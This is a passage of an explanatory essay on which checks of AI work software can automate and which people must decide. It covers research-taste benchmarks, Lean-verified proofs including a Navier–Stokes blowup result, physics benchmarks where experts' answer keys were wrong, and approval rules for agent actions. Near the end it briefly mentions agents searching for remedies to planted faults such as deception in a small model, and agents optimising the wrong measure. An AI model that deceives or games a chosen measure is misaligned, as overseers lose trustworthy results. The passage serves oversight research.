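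The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal 60% of the time. The others scored between about 41% and the high 50s, and guessing would score 50%. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test can't rank them reliably. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance despite being among the leading models on general tests of agents, so strength in other tasks doesn't reliably carry over to this one.

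Baig and colleagues found two reasons for the poor scores. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. When the researchers removed the question, models' scores on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

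This second fault resembles verification without validation. The models checked whether a proposal answered the question as posed, while the experts judged whether the research would be worth doing. A model that grades this way would favor a neat answer even when the question was bad.

The experts' advantage may be smaller than the gap between 77% and 60%, because the benchmark includes only pairs on which somebody had a strong opinion. On ordinary pairs, the experts agreed with each other barely more often than they would by chance. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that the people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. Fable 5 did score higher with more effort, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest, but extra effort didn't consistently help the other models.

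### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, software can check some work more reliably than any person. A mathematician or an AI model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and the chosen axioms, including steps a person might miss when tired or skip as obvious. People can then know that the conclusion follows without reading the proof or trusting its author.

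Somebody still has to read the statement a proof establishes, because the kernel doesn't check whether it means what people think. Formal languages have conventions that can surprise readers. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and dividing by zero also gives 0. A theorem that relies on either convention by accident may be correct but mean something different from what its author intended.

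OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, published in September 2026, shows how much can depend on the statement being proved. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow governed by these equations of fluid motion can develop infinite speeds, called blowup. According to Live Science (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The proof shows that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer has checked it.

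If the formal statement had not required the outside force to be smooth, a proof could have used a force that was itself infinite at some point. The kernel would have accepted that proof, but the result would have been worthless. The official description of the Millennium Prize problem allows an outside force in a proof of blowup, so OpenAI's theorem answers the question as written. But many mathematicians most wanted to know what a fluid does without any outside force. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof of blowup in that case in November, also in a form that a computer can check.

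The kernel can confirm that each proof is correct, but only people can decide which theorem answers the question they care about. To decide, they need to read only each theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, which is much less than the full proof. This is much easier than reviewing a consultant's report, where any sentence could contain an error.

### When the model is right and the answer key is wrong

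Most subjects have no equivalent of Lean, but some have answers that are easy to check. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of them for less than $3 each on average.

The researchers avoided using a model as a grader because it would have been another source of error. One problem originally asked for a formula for the rate at which axions (hypothetical particles) turn into light inside a solid. People can write the same formula in many ways, so the researchers specified the particle's mass and other quantities and asked for two numbers instead. The numbers were hard to guess, and checking them took no expertise.

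At first the team thought that Astra had got several more problems wrong. When the experts rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution every time. If there had been four such errors and nobody had rechecked, Astra would have scored 90% instead of 98%, and readers would have blamed the model for the experts' mistakes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts found broken evaluations when they regraded answers to other physics tests, and concludes that leading models had come close to full marks.

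Astra in effect provided a second check based on different knowledge. But Chandra and colleagues describe rechecking problems where the expert's and the model's answers differed, which can't reveal errors that both share. Shared errors are unlikely when answers are this hard to guess, but they are possible because some experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems.

*PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, points out that matching numbers don't by themselves show that an analytical argument is valid. This may not matter to an engineer who needs only the number, but a physicist who wants to apply the argument to a different problem has to check the argument as well.

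### Which checks to automate

Machines are good at checks where people have already settled what counts as right. The table applies this to the outputs discussed above.

| Output | What software or a model can check | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Whether each source exists and contains the quoted words | Whether the evidence justifies the advice |
| Code | Whether it runs, passes its tests and avoids known weaknesses | Whether the tests describe what users need |
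| Mathematical proof | Whether every step follows | Whether the statement says what people meant |
| Calculation | Whether the answer matches an independent one | Whether it is the right calculation to do |
| Agent's action | Whether it is on the list of permitted actions | What belongs on the list |

Some entries in the middle column are more reliable than others. A proof checker's results are consistent and dependable, but a model that looks for quotations can miss some, so people should still test it on planted errors. The division can also change. A model can help to judge whether evidence supports a recommendation, and as models improve they may do this better than a hurried reviewer.

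Recent tests suggest that models are better at pursuing a research goal than at choosing one. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models and 24 human experts fixed research problems in AI and measured how efficiently they designed experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Chandra and colleagues have a similar impression that physics agents asked to suggest new problems focus on details people may find uninteresting.

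Better models may close this gap too, because choosing questions well is an ability like any other. But even a model with excellent judgement would need to know whose purposes it was serving. The hospital in the health-cost case would still have to choose between saving money and reaching the sickest patients. People can ask a model to set out the consequences of each choice, but somebody must have the right to choose and must answer to the patients for the result.

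Anthropic has applied this division to its own safety research. It gives AI agents one known fault at a time, such as deception in a small model, and has them search for a remedy. A benchmark tests whether the remedy works. The company considers this comparatively safe to automate, because catching the agents' mistakes doesn't depend on fallible human judgment. The argument is reasonable if the benchmark measures the right thing. frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people still have to decide which measures are worth improving and why. If they choose badly, the agents will improve the wrong measure much faster than people could.

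People also have to decide which of an agent's actions need approval first. If every step needed it, reviewers would be in the same position as the official with 60 cases a day, and would soon approve without reading. An organisation can let an agent edit a copy of a file freely, since somebody can restore the original, and require approval before it deletes records, pays money or contacts a customer. Software can enforce this rule without fail, but somebody who knows the business has to choose which actions it covers, because only they will know that a routine-looking address update could send a claimant's letters to the wrong house.
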